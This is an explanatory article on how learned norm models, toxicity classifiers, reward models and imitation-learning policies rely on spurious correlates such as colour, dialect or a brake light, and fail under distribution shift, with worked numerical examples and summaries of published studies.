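# Spurious correlates in learned norm models and their failure under distribution shift

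## What a learned norm model is and how an agent uses it

A learned norm model is a function, fitted to examples, that estimates how likely a behaviour in a given situation is to violate a norm. Designers use these models when an artificial agent must follow rules that nobody has fully written down, such as how customers queue in a shop or how loudly visitors may talk in a museum. As the agent pursues its task, the norm model scores its actions, and the scores change which actions are worth taking. This approach fails when the model has learned something that merely accompanied violations in the examples instead of what makes an act a violation.

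### The basic terms

A *norm* is a standard that sorts behaviour into permitted and forbidden and that people uphold through their reactions. A public swimming pool, for example, permits walking along the edge and forbids running. A *sanction* is an observable response that marks behaviour as forbidden, such as the lifeguard's whistle at the pool. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a community with norms and sanctions. Its members can make forbidden moves in a grid world, but a member who does gets a red X that everyone can see. Real sanctions are rarely that clear, because people mostly sanction through silence, avoidance or exclusion (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026, *Reading the Room*), which often leaves the offender to guess which rule they broke.

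Suppose someone films the pool for a month and trains a norm model on the clips, with the whistle as the label. Running is a *causal feature* because it makes the act a violation. If the child in the clip walked instead, the correct verdict would change. Suppose also that most of that month's runners belonged to a school swimming club whose members wear yellow caps. The yellow cap is a *spurious correlate* because it predicts the whistle in the training data, but putting one on a walking child would not make walking a violation.

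Then the club switches to blue caps, and the pool starts lending yellow ones to beginners. This is a *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations in the training data and those the model now meets. A model that relied on caps will flag beginners who walk and fail to flag club members who run. *Held-out accuracy*, the accuracy on unseen examples from the same source as the training data, does not reveal this problem. If the trainer sets aside a fifth of the month's clips for testing, yellow caps and running occur together in those clips too, so the cap-based model scores well.

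Training examples come from four main sources. Observed sanctions, like the whistle, take each label from a community's own reaction, and a designer can train a classifier on them directly. Labelled text pairs written descriptions with verdicts. *NormBank* (2023), for instance, ties norms to a setting and to the role, age and gender of the people in it. Compliant demonstrations show only what rule-abiding people do, so the learner has to infer prohibitions from what they avoid. Preferences come from people who compare two behaviours and pick the more acceptable one.

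### A text-trained norm model from 2021

One simple early system, described in *Learning Norms from Stories* (2019), learned from *Goofus & Gallant*, a long-running comic strip in the American children's magazine *Highlights*. Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does. Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues took 1,387 sentences from strips of 1995 to 2017 and labelled everything Gallant does as normative, meaning in line with what society expects, and everything Goofus does as non-normative. They also replaced the two names with pronouns. Otherwise, a classifier could have scored almost perfectly by using the names, without learning anything about conduct.

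They then fine-tuned BERT, a language model, on half of the sentences. BERT matched the strip's labels on 90.8% of the other half, compared with 81.8% for twenty human participants.

The same classifier was less accurate on other kinds of text. On plot outlines from *Plotto*, a 1920s handbook for fiction writers, it reached 74.1% accuracy without further training. The precision and recall that Frazier and colleagues report imply that about three-quarters of those outlines belonged to one class, so always choosing that class would have been about as accurate. The classifier did carry some signal, since its Matthews correlation was 0.34 and a constant answer would score zero. On summaries of science-fiction stories, its accuracy fell to 65%, while the best of the other models reached 73.1%.

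*Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues, 2021) cites higher figures for this transfer, 83% and 85%, but the 2019 results reach that range only after extra training on the new texts. The 2021 paper's contribution was to use the classifier, with no further training, to guide reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward.

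The agents played text games. At each step the game supplied a description of the room and a list of available commands. A bare command such as "eat carrot" is too short to classify well, so crowd workers wrote three fuller sentences for each one, and the system drew one of the three at random each time. The classifier took that sentence and returned two unbounded numbers, $L_{\text{norm}}$, its confidence that the behaviour was normative, and $L_{\neg\text{norm}}$, its confidence that it was not.

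Al Nahian and colleagues tried three ways of using these numbers. One multiplied the game's reward by $L_{\text{norm}}$. Another multiplied it by the difference:

$$R = R_{\text{game}} \times (L_{\text{norm}} - L_{\neg\text{norm}})$$

With this formula, a reward becomes a punishment when the classifier judges the act more likely to be "non-normative" than normative. When the game gives zero reward for an act, both formulas leave the reward at zero, however kind or cruel the act is. The last method, policy shaping, changed the agent's action scores instead of the reward. It multiplied the agent's own score for each available action by the same difference, and the agent then chose an action using the adjusted scores.

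The three games set task and norm against each other in different ways:

- In a playground game, an agent could win without offending anyone. An agent trained on the game's reward alone skipped the optional actions, while plain multiplication by $L_{\text{norm}}$ and policy shaping both led to agents that took "normative" actions about 40% of the time. The count is generous, though. It took in every action that was neither on the shortest path to the goal nor a cause of failure, which on its face includes annoying one's teammates.
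- In a superhero game, the shortest way to stop a bank robbery ran through violence. The reward-only agent took it. Both multiplying methods produced agents that kept almost entirely to the longer, peaceful route, and policy shaping favoured that route less consistently.
- In a post office game, every act of help cost the agent some reward. Only policy shaping produced an agent that helped people to any extent, and its task score was about 40% of the best observed.

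The classifier's scores were often strange. Averaged over the phrasings, "annoy teammates" scored as more normative than non-normative (0.345 against 0.218), while "go south" scored as less normative than non-normative (0.279 against 0.365). In a separate test on the superhero game, the team trained one agent on each of the three sets of sentences. Two of the agents strongly preferred peaceful acts, and the third mixed peaceful and violent ones. The available acts were the same for all three, so the wording alone had changed what the agents learned to do, acting as a spurious correlate.

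This system is no longer current, but the comic strip is still in use. *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment* (2025) adds the drawings to the text, and a task of naming the principle that an act follows or breaks. To steer agents, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues train separate classifiers for killing, deception, spying and other harms in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025). They combine the classifiers' scores with the choices of an already trained agent, so the agent needs no retraining. By 2026, Li and colleagues were testing large language models that write a hypothesis about the local norm in plain words and revise it as they go.

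### Penalties and hard constraints

More commonly, designers subtract the norm model's score instead of multiplying by it. Write $\hat{v}(s,a)$ for the estimated probability that action $a$ in situation $s$ violates a norm. At each step the agent then receives

$$r_{\text{task}}(s,a) - \lambda\,\hat{v}(s,a)$$

and it learns to maximise the total. The weight $\lambda$, a positive number that the designer picks, is the price of one certain violation in units of task reward. Li and colleagues use this form with the actual sanction, one or zero, in place of the estimate.

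With a hard constraint instead of a penalty, the agent maximises task reward alone, but only among courses of action whose expected violations stay at or below some level $\varepsilon$.

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) illustrates the difference with a self-driving taxi that has a customer and a free parking space nearby. Stopping on the road is worth 100 points and breaks a norm. Driving on to the parking space at the speed limit is worth 60 and breaks none. Under a penalty, the taxi stops illegally whenever $\lambda$ is below 40. Alcaraz advises against penalties because, if the task reward has no upper bound, some reward may be large enough to outweigh the penalty for any violation. The thesis instead proposes a strict ranking, in which the agent first keeps only the actions with the fewest expected violations and then takes the most rewarding of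 those. The taxi therefore drives on to the parking space, however many points the illegal stop is worth. If every available action breaks some norm, the agent still acts and breaks as few as it can, whereas a strict limit of zero violations would rule out every action.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make a related criticism of penalties across deep learning. A penalty weight sets how much violation is traded against the objective, but the designer learns the resulting level of violation only after training. Sometimes no weight gives the right level. Their example is to minimise $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ at or below some $\varepsilon$ smaller than 1. The correct answer is $x = \arcsin \varepsilon$. If a penalty $c \sin x$ replaces the limit, the minimum is at $\pi/2$ for every $c$ below 1, which breaks the limit, and at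 0 for every $c$ above 1, which leaves $\cos x$ at its maximum. Ramirez and colleagues accept penalties for soft preferences, and many norms are soft, since a courier with urgent medicine, for example, may reasonably cut a greeting short.

A constraint does not, however, correct a norm model that relies on the wrong feature, because it limits the estimate $\hat{v}$ and not actual violations of the norm. Suppose a robot attendant at the pool has a norm model that predicts a violation whenever it sees a yellow cap, and a beginner needs a yellow cap. With a penalty, the robot still fetches the cap if the task reward outweighs the penalty, but with a strict constraint it never fetches it.

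### Why "spurious" needs care with norms

In statistics, a correlation is spurious when two things go together by chance or because a third thing causes both, not because one causes the other. Machine-learning researchers rarely use the word that way. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers and found only 12 that framed spuriousness causally. The rest mostly judged a correlation by its practical effects, in one or more of four senses.

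| Sense | A model should rely only on correlations that... | Papers | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalizability | hold on unseen data | 126 | Grass predicts "cow" until the cow stands in a desert |
| Relevance | bear on the task | 104 | Flowers count as evidence for an insect |
| Harmfulness | do no social or ethical harm | 80 | A toxicity filter flags neutral uses of the word "gay" |
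| Human-likeness | a person would use for the same task | 53 | A classifier goes by an animal's fur and ignores its shape |

Each sense depends on a decision that the data cannot supply: which new data, which task, whose idea of harm, or which people. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) illustrates this for relevance with a well-known test case in which a model sorts photographs into waterbirds and landbirds. Models often rely on the background, which is spurious because a landbird in front of a lake is still a landbird. But if the designer wanted to sort the pictures by habitat, the background would be relevant and the bird would be spurious.

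A community's own reactions determine what a norm label means, unlike the label on a bird photograph, whose meaning zoology fixes in advance. Wynn and colleagues note that group enforcement can stabilise almost any arbitrary rule.

Feather colour is a good example. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) draws on an ethnography of the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil whose men use only dark feathers on their arrows. A learner that copied only what makes an arrow work might well discard the colour as incidental. But the villagers mock the one man who uses bright feathers (his arrows are also unusually long), and he does not socialise with them. The Awá associate bright feathers with spirits and ancestors, and women use them to make ritual ornaments. Colour is a causal feature among the Awá. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call such norms "silly rules"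 because keeping them brings nobody else a direct material benefit, not because they are unimportant to the people who keep them.

Place and identity can matter just as much. Loud speech may be welcome outdoors but rude in a cinema, and *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) holds that what is appropriate also depends strongly on who the actor is taken to be. In Alcaraz's example, taxis in service are exempt from the ban on stopping in the road, except on a fast road or near a free parking space. Of the 50 norms that Li and colleagues devised, 12 depend only on which square an agent enters. Some others reserve doors or seats for a social group, which agents display by the colour of their shirts, so a norm model in that world is sometimes right to respond to shirt colour.

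Such a seating norm also shows that the four senses can classify the same feature differently. Shirt colour is relevant to the verdict, it keeps predicting the verdict for as long as the community keeps the norm, and a human newcomer would use it too. A reader concerned with harm might still object to any model that sorts people by group. That objection is to the norm, and it applies even if the model has learned the norm perfectly. Whether a feature is causal or spurious depends only on whether changing it, and nothing else, changes the community's correct verdict.

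A designer therefore cannot solve the problem just by deleting colour, place and identity from the model's inputs. The yellow cap is spurious at the first pool because the lifeguard does not whistle at walkers who wear one. At a pool that reserves its fast lane for club members in yellow caps, the same cap shows who may swim there.

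## How incidental features come to predict violations

At the swimming pool, yellow caps came to predict the whistle because the school club supplied both the caps and most of the runners. The club is a *confounder*, a common cause of the caps and the running. Confounding is one of four ways an incidental feature gets into training data.

A violation can also leave a trace. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a child who has stolen a cookie and still has chocolate all over their face. An adult who missed the theft can disapprove on that evidence alone. But the chocolate does not make the act a theft. It is a good guide only while stolen cookies are the usual source of chocolate on children's faces, so it is unreliable at a birthday party where children are given chocolate cake.

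Selective data collection can create a correlation that does not exist outside the dataset. Suppose the pool's staff take their clips of running from the crowded evening session and their clips of permitted behaviour from the quiet morning one. Artificial light then predicts violations, even if morning swimmers run just as often. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* calls such correlations *sampling-induced*, and contrasts them with *world-induced* ones, which also hold outside the dataset. Fairer sampling would remove the correlation between artificial light and violations, but not the one between waterbirds and water, because waterbirds spend more time there. Location can easily become a predictor through either kind of correlation. The same survey mentions models for diagnosing pneumonia or dementia that relied on hospital identifiers, presumably because some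 hospitals contributed more sick patients than others.

Finally, a label may record something other than disapproval. Lifeguards also whistle to clear the water before a thunderstorm, and Vinitsky and colleagues point out that drivers honk to warn of danger as well as to scold. A model trained to treat every whistle as a sanction will learn to classify swimming under dark clouds as a violation, although the swimmers have done nothing wrong.

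### Why a model prefers the incidental feature

A correlate does harm only if the model relies on it, and the data usually contain the causal feature as well. A small invented example shows why a model may still rely on the correlate instead.

A robot tidies a hospital ward and must not move any item that is in use. In the ward where its training data was collected, nurses usually keep items in use on red trays and everything else on white ones, so tray colour correctly indicates whether an item is in use 95% of the time. The robot also has a sensor that detects this with 90% accuracy. Being in use is the causal feature, and the red tray is a spurious correlate.

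Assume that half of all items are in use and that the two cues are independent given use, meaning that the sensor errs just as often when the tray colour matches as when it does not. A thousand training cases then divide like this:

| | Tray colour matches use | Tray colour does not match |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor right | 855 | 45 |
| Sensor wrong | 95 | 5 |

The best possible predictor weighs each cue by its *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of how often the cue is right divided by how often it is wrong. This is $\ln(0.90/0.10) = \ln 9 \approx 2.20$ for the sensor and $\ln(0.95/0.05) = \ln 19 \approx 2.94$ for the tray. Under the two assumptions, the predictor can add the weight of each cue that points towards use and subtract the weight of each cue that points away from it.

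Take an item on a red tray that the sensor reports as idle. The total is

$$\ln 19 - \ln 9 = \ln \tfrac{19}{9} \approx 0.75$$

which corresponds to a probability of $19/28$, or about 0.68, that the item is in use. The table gives the same answer: the cues conflict in 140 cases, and the tray is right in 95 of them.

So whenever the tray and the sensor disagree, the best predictor goes with the tray. The sensor affects the predictor's confidence but never its prediction. The predictor is 95% accurate both in training and on held-out cases from the same ward.

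If the robot moves to a ward where nurses take whichever tray is nearest, colour becomes random and the predictor's accuracy drops to 50%. The sensor alone would have been 90% accurate in both wards. The robot now leaves idle items on red trays and carries off white trays that a nurse is still using. The predictor is also overconfident. When tray colour and the sensor agree, it estimates a more than 99% chance that they are right, but in the new ward the true figure is 90%. When they conflict, it estimates a 68% chance that colour is right, but the true figure is now 10%.

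More data from the first ward would not have helped, because the predictor had already learned that ward perfectly. It relied on colour because its information about use was noisier than its information about colour. With a sensor that was right 96% of the time, the best predictor would have followed the sensor instead. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* reports the same pattern in trained models, which tend to adopt a shortcut when the relevant feature is noisier than the spurious one.

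A better sensor still does not guarantee that a network will learn to recognise use, because real networks are not ideal predictors. Training lowers their average error without specifying how, so they often learn whichever feature is easier, and they may rely on one kind of feature over another, such as shape over colour, when both predict equally well. Very large networks can also memorise the few cases in which the shortcut fails, here the 50 mismatched trays, without learning to recognise use.

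### Colour and nearness in the Classifier Norm Model

In the ward, the designer knew which cue was right. The Classifier Norm Model, which Vinitsky and colleagues built for groups of simulated agents, learns what the group forbids only from whom the group punishes, so it has no known correct cue to compare against.

The agents play two games. In Allelopathic Harvest, sixteen agents share a field of red, green and blue berries. Each colour grows faster the larger its share of the field, so everybody gains if they all plant the same one. They disagree about which, because half get double reward for eating red berries and the other half for green. Planting also takes time away from eating, which tempts each agent to leave the planting to others. The second game, Clean Up with Startup Problem, has the same structure, but the agents clean up two kinds of pollution and eat apples.

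Agents can punish each other with a short-range beam. The first zap freezes the target for 25 steps. A second zap soon afterwards deducts 10 points from the target and removes it from the game for another 25 steps.

An agent also takes on the colour of whatever it last planted or cleaned. Eating can turn it back to grey, so a grey agent is typically a free-rider. The designers added this rule so that an agent's recent behaviour would be visible at a glance, like chocolate on the face.

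One glance is all the classifier gets. Whenever an agent has another within range of its beam, the system stores an example. The input $c$ is a single frame, the picture the first agent saw just before it decided. The label $z$ is 1 if it then zapped and 0 if it did not. From these examples each agent trains its own classifier $\Psi$, which estimates the probability of a zap, by minimising the binary cross-entropy loss over all $M$ examples:

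$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{(c,z)} \Big[ z \log \Psi(c) + (1-z)\log\big(1-\Psi(c)\big) \Big]$$

The loss is low when the classifier gives a high probability to zaps that happened and a low one to zaps that did not. Each training batch contains 32 examples of zapping and 1,024 of restraint, but averaging the loss separately over each set gives them equal weight. An output of 0.5 therefore means that the scene is as typical of zapping as of restraint, not that a zap has a 50% chance of happening.

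The classifier then changes the agent's reward for zapping. An agent that zaps gets a bonus $\alpha$ if its classifier's output is at least 0.5 and a penalty $\beta$ if the output is lower. An agent that doesn't zap gets neither. In the main experiments, $\beta$ was twice $\alpha$. Unlike the penalties described earlier, which apply to an agent's own predicted violations, this scheme rewards an agent for punishing the same behaviour as the group. Agents learn to comply because the others zap them.

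The method worked well by the games' own measures. The classifiers soon predicted zaps with high balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on zaps and on restraint). On average, one colour came to fill more than half of the berry field, and the group's total reward rose in both games. Some groups settled on blue, which no agent preferred.

It is much less clear what the classifiers had learned. Colour predicts zaps because it reflects past conduct. Nearness to food predicts them because agents also zap rivals to win a contested berry or apple, and the label does not distinguish these zaps from zaps at shirkers. The examples also exclude conduct out of range of every beam.

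Because a single frame was enough for high accuracy, Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that the first norms were simple, such as zapping an agent that might compete for a visible berry, or zapping agents of a particular colour. A norm of zapping competitors would reflect rivalry over food and would not depend on who does the planting.

The study never separates colour from conduct, so it cannot test the guess. An experimenter could colour a hard-working agent grey, or a free-rider red, and look at the classifier's output. Some mismatches already occur in the games. In the cleaning game, an agent can eat 20 apples in a row before it turns grey, but Vinitsky and colleagues do not report the classifier's output for an agent in that state. Their main evidence that a norm exists is that agents of different colours get zapped at different rates, which could result from either a norm about colour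 or a norm about work.

A detail in the appendix suggests that an agent's colour mattered in its own right. In an earlier version of the berry game, agents turned grey as soon as they ate, and once nearly all the berries matched, even a willing planter had little left to plant. Agents learned to recolour berries rapidly so that others would not mistake them for free-riders. The designers removed this behaviour by making an agent that eats turn grey with probability $1-m$, where $m$ is the share of the most common berry colour. At a share of 90%, an agent that eats usually keeps its colour.

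If the agents zap every grey agent regardless of what it has done, grey causes the sanction, so by the definition used here colour is a causal feature rather than a spurious correlate. The bonus pushes the group in that direction. An agent whose classifier relies on colour earns a reward for zapping by colour, and its zaps become training examples for the other agents. A correlate can therefore become the norm while the classifiers are still learning. This could not happen at the pool, where the lifeguard keeps whistling at runners regardless of what the model has learned about caps.

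Vinitsky and colleagues froze the classifiers after 50 or 100 million steps, depending on the game. When they left them unfrozen in the cleaning game, the group's total reward rose sharply and then fell. They could not establish why, but they suggest two explanations. The first is that free-riding disappears quickly while agents that are still exploring keep zapping at random, so most of the remaining zaps may hit cooperative agents and train the classifier to mark them for punishment. The second is that the classifier may simply forget how to classify a colour that no longer appears in its training data. Under either explanation, the norm's success caused a distribution shift by removing the violations the classifier had been learning from.

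Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier can only learn norms that have a visible cue correlated with the behaviour, and they propose giving it short video clips instead of single frames. A clip would show the act itself, but it would also show the agent's colour, so the classifier could learn to rely on either.

### Identity and dialect in toxicity classifiers

A model can also learn to rely on who performed an act. Frazier and colleagues guarded against this by replacing the names Goofus and Gallant with pronouns. Identity is harder to remove from ordinary text. The best-studied cases come from toxicity classifiers, which are norm models for speech that estimate how likely readers are to find a comment rude or abusive.

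Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, trained a toxicity classifier on 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles. Early versions gave the sentence "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but in only 0.5% of comments overall. In their test data, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training data had the same share, then about $0.03 \times 0.096 / 0.005$, or 58%, of the comments containing "gay" were toxic, so a classifier that flagged every comment containing the word would have been right more often than not. The network could use context, but there were too few harmless comments containing the word for training to penalise this shortcut. Words such as "atheist" and "feminist" were no more common in toxic comments than elsewhere, so the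 network could not use them in the same way.

Dialect also affects toxicity scores, even when the text mentions no group. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) entered pairs of phrases into Perspective API, a public toxicity scorer from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. "I saw him yesterday" scored 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" scored 95%, although the second phrase means the same thing in African American English and is not rude in that dialect.

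"The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection" (Sap et al., 2019) traces classifiers' bias against African American English to their training data. In one widely used set of about 25,000 tweets, the label "offensive" had a correlation of 0.42 with the estimated probability that a tweet was in African American English. In a second set, the correlation with the label "abusive" was 0.35. A classifier trained on the first set wrongly labelled 46.3% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. But its overall accuracy was higher on the African American English tweets, at 94.3% against 87.5%, so a trainer who checked only accuracy by group would have concluded that the model served these speakers better.

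Two of the four routes appear here. The search for tweets for the first set began with 1,000 terms from an online database of hate speech, and 77% of the tweets collected were labeled "offensive". That left few harmless tweets in the dialect for a model to learn from.

The labels also partly reflected what the raters did not know. Sap and colleagues asked crowd workers to judge 1,351 tweets, and told some workers the likely dialect or race of the author. Without that information, workers said 42.5% of the African American English tweets could offend someone. The figure fell to 33.1% for workers who were told the dialect and to 30.1% for those prompted to think about race. The tweets were the same, so the difference came from the raters, although some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

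This experiment is stronger evidence than the raw flagging rates, which are evidence of bias only if one assumes, as Sap and colleagues openly do, that the average tweet is equally toxic in both dialects. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) found a similar pattern in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*. They trained classifiers on five sets of tweets, and the classifiers from all five predicted abuse at substantially higher rates for African American English.

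Raters' beliefs matter as well as their knowledge. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) cites a 2022 follow-up in which people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language that way. The paper also observes that African American English is a variety of English, the language for which developers have the most data. A general shortage of text therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

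Sometimes, though, a speaker's identity does affect whether speech violates a norm. Some communities have reclaimed slurs that outsiders once used against them, and a reclaimed word can express affection when a member says it but remain an insult from anyone else. In these cases identity is a causal feature rather than an incidental one, but a classifier that receives only the text often cannot determine it and has to rely on the word itself.

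### Where these effects stand now

Much of the software in those studies is old. Perspective API will shut down on December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that toxic-bert, an older open classifier that people still use, scores African American English as 1.8 times as toxic as standard American English on average. Large language models have since taken over much of this work, and their errors look different.

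The identity-term effect has largely faded in at least some current language models. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four of them on 421 sentence templates from HateCheck, a public test suite for hate speech detection, changing only the group mentioned in each sentence. All four had a balanced accuracy above 0.95 on the full suite. Differences between groups in how often the models flagged harmless sentences mostly disappeared when the sentences were otherwise identical. The remaining differences in the full suite come from reclaimed slurs, which the suite includes for only some groups.

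The opposite error persists. Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and for DeepSeek Flash the gap was 4.4 points. The models' explanations suggest how this happens. In 22 of the 30 templates where Hy4 missed the statement about women, it called the hostility personal or denied that a group was targeted, while for at least one other group it cited protected status. A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, but the verdicts did change with the group, and adding a definition of hate speech that lists sex as a protected characteristic did not close the gap.

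Results on natural text look worse but are harder to interpret. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav et al., 2026) examined the filters that developers use to clean training text and the *guardrail* models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. Llama Guard, a guardrail from Meta, flagged 38.1% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 21.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. The comparison covers only sentences that at least one filter had already flagged, and the two groups of sentences differed in other respects, so part of the difference may come from what else they discuss. Two student annotators reviewed a sample of 500 sentences and would have kept 91.3% of those the guardrails flagged.

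Models still clearly fail on reclaimed slurs. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight language models and moderation systems on 300 social media posts that members of the relevant communities had judged as reclaimed or derogatory. The systems' agreement with those judgments, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level), ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across all posts. For the slur reclaimed in Black communities, nearly every system scored below zero. One moderation system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed post and almost every derogatory one, so it was in effect detecting the word. Its makers designed it for a different task, screening requests to chatbots. The general-purpose models tested, such as GPT-4o, are well behind the strongest of late 2026. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt improved some models' labels and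 worsened others'.

Dialect also affects *reward models*, which learn from people's comparisons to score a language model's answers, and these scores serve as the reward in its training. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) translated 1,843 test items into African American Language, their term for the dialect, using rules that native speakers had checked. On the translated items, all 17 reward models were less accurate at picking the answer that the benchmark marks as better, by an average of 4 percentage points. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them.

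All 17 models also scored the translated answers lower than the originals. Stilted translation may partly explain this, since raters had found the output of one of the rule sets only moderately natural. On pairs that people had written, six models favoured mainstream English, nine favoured the dialect and two showed no clear preference. The evidence for a general bias against the dialect is mixed, but the loss of accuracy can matter in individual cases. For the question "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", one model correctly scored a refusal above an answer that supplied a number. When the question and both answers were in the dialect, it scored the answer with the PIN higher.

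## Causal confusion when an agent imitates compliant behaviour

Recordings of people following rules don't label acts as permitted or forbidden, as a whistle, a zap or a rater's verdict does. A designer who has only these recordings can skip the norm model and train an agent to imitate the people in them, hoping that it will learn their norms along with the task. But the agent may learn to respond to something that accompanied the demonstrators' choices without causing them, an error researchers call *causal confusion*.

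### Behavioural cloning and the brake light

The simplest way to imitate is *behavioural cloning*, which treats imitation as ordinary prediction. The trainer collects $N$ pairs of an observation $x_i$ and the action $a_i$ that the demonstrator took, then fits a *policy* $\pi$, a function from observations to actions, by minimising the average error:

$$\min_\pi \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(\pi(x_i), a_i\big)$$

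The loss $\ell$ grows as the policy's output differs more from the demonstrated action. Once the policy is in control, however, each action changes what it observes next, so a low imitation error does not guarantee success when deployed, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example, a thought experiment in which two networks learn to drive from video of a human driver. One network's video includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other's has the dashboard covered. Both networks fit the recordings well. The first can do so by relying on the light, because a driver who is braking in one frame is nearly always still braking in the next. On the road, the network trained without the dashboard brakes for pedestrians, but the one trained with it brakes only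 when the light is already on. Since only braking turns the light on, that network never starts braking.

Braking turns on the dashboard brake light, but the network treats the light as the cause of braking. A network whose input includes the light drives worse than one without it, despite having more information. De Haan and colleagues regard this as the telltale symptom of causal confusion.

### Observing a feature and setting it

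Their causal diagram has one node for each feature of the current observation, $X_1, \dots, X_n$, and one for the demonstrator's action, $A$. Some features, such as the pedestrian, have arrows to the action, but others, such as the brake light, do not. The previous observation and action together form a common cause, $Z$, with arrows to the current features. When a pedestrian steps into the road, the driver brakes, which turns on the light. A moment later the pedestrian is still in the road, so the driver keeps braking. The light and the braking are therefore correlated, although no arrow runs from the light to the action.

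Recordings show $p(A \mid X)$, the probability of an action when a feature is observed to have some value. To work under distribution shift, a policy must be based on $p(A \mid do(X))$, the probability of the action if someone set the feature to that value from outside. The *do-operator* represents this intervention by deleting the arrows into the feature and leaving the rest of the causal diagram unchanged.

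Some invented numbers show how far apart the two can be. Suppose the driver brakes in 10% of all frames, and in 95% of the frames where the light is on. If a mechanic rewired the light to come on at random, the driver would still brake in 10% of the frames, lit or unlit. So

$$p(\text{brake} \mid \text{light on}) = 0.95, \qquad p(\text{brake} \mid do(\text{light on})) = 0.10$$

Tray colours stopped being a reliable cue for the hospital robot when it moved to another ward. An imitator can cause a distribution shift even in the same environment, because its own actions now determine whether the light is on.

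### Adding the previous action

De Haan and colleagues tested the idea by adding the demonstrator's previous action to the policy's input, as a stand-in for the brake light. The five simulated tasks were MountainCar (a weak car must rock its way out of a valley), Hopper (a one-legged robot), and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The demonstrators were agents that had learned the tasks by reinforcement learning.

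In the "confounded" version of MountainCar and Hopper, the input included the previous action. In the "original" version, random noise replaced it. For the Atari games, the confounded version showed a number in the corner of the screen that indicated the previous action, and the original version left the screen unchanged. The networks and demonstrations were otherwise the same.

All the policies reached nearly zero error on held-out demonstrations. When they acted in the environment, the original policies approached the demonstrator's reward as the number of demonstrations grew. The confounded ones needed many more demonstrations to catch up, or never did. In Pong, the confounded policy had a lower held-out loss than the original but earned less reward, so a trainer who chose between them by held-out loss would have picked the worse policy.

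Those correlates were added deliberately, but the paper also reproduces a more natural case, a driving comparison from Wang, Devin and colleagues (2019), *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving*. They trained policies on 2.5 million frames from the video game Grand Theft Auto V, with the game's navigation system as the demonstrator. The policies received the view ahead and an overhead plan of nearby cars and pedestrians. For some policies, the plan also showed the car's own recent path.

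| | Held-out loss | Distance between interventions | Interventions per 100 m | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

Both papers call the loss "perplexity", but it is a cross-entropy, since perplexity cannot fall below 1. An intervention is counted when the game's driver took over because the car had been stuck for 30 seconds. The policy with history predicted the demonstrator better but drove worse. A second pair of policies, which saw the plan with north always at the top, showed the same reversal (losses of 0.853 with history and 0.969 without, and distances of 96.70 and 235.85 respectively).

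The evidence is only suggestive. Collision rates varied widely between runs, and the distances, if in metres, do not fit the intervention rates, so the ranking is more reliable than the size of the differences. The comparison also does not show what the network relied on. A recent path shows how the car has just been steering, so copying that steering is a plausible explanation, but Wang and colleagues blame overfitting to the demonstrator's data.

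### Is the fault really causal?

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, reject the diagnosis of causal confusion. They argue that the tests with the previous action had no hidden confounder, because the learner could observe every relevant variable. Once a network takes the pedestrian into account, the light adds no information about whether the driver will brake. A flexible enough network with unlimited data on every combination of pedestrian and light would therefore ignore the light. They attribute the failure to limited data or an unsuitable network, made worse by feedback. If the car brakes once by mistake, the light comes on, and the network responds to it by continuing to brake.

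Feedback can greatly increase the number of errors a policy makes. Suppose a policy errs with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step in the demonstrator's own situations, and a run lasts $T$ steps. If errors did not affect later situations, the expected number would be $T\varepsilon$. In the worst case, one error leads the policy into situations that no demonstration covers, where it errs at every remaining step, and the bound on the expected number rises to $T^2\varepsilon$. With 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, that is 10 errors instead of 0.1.

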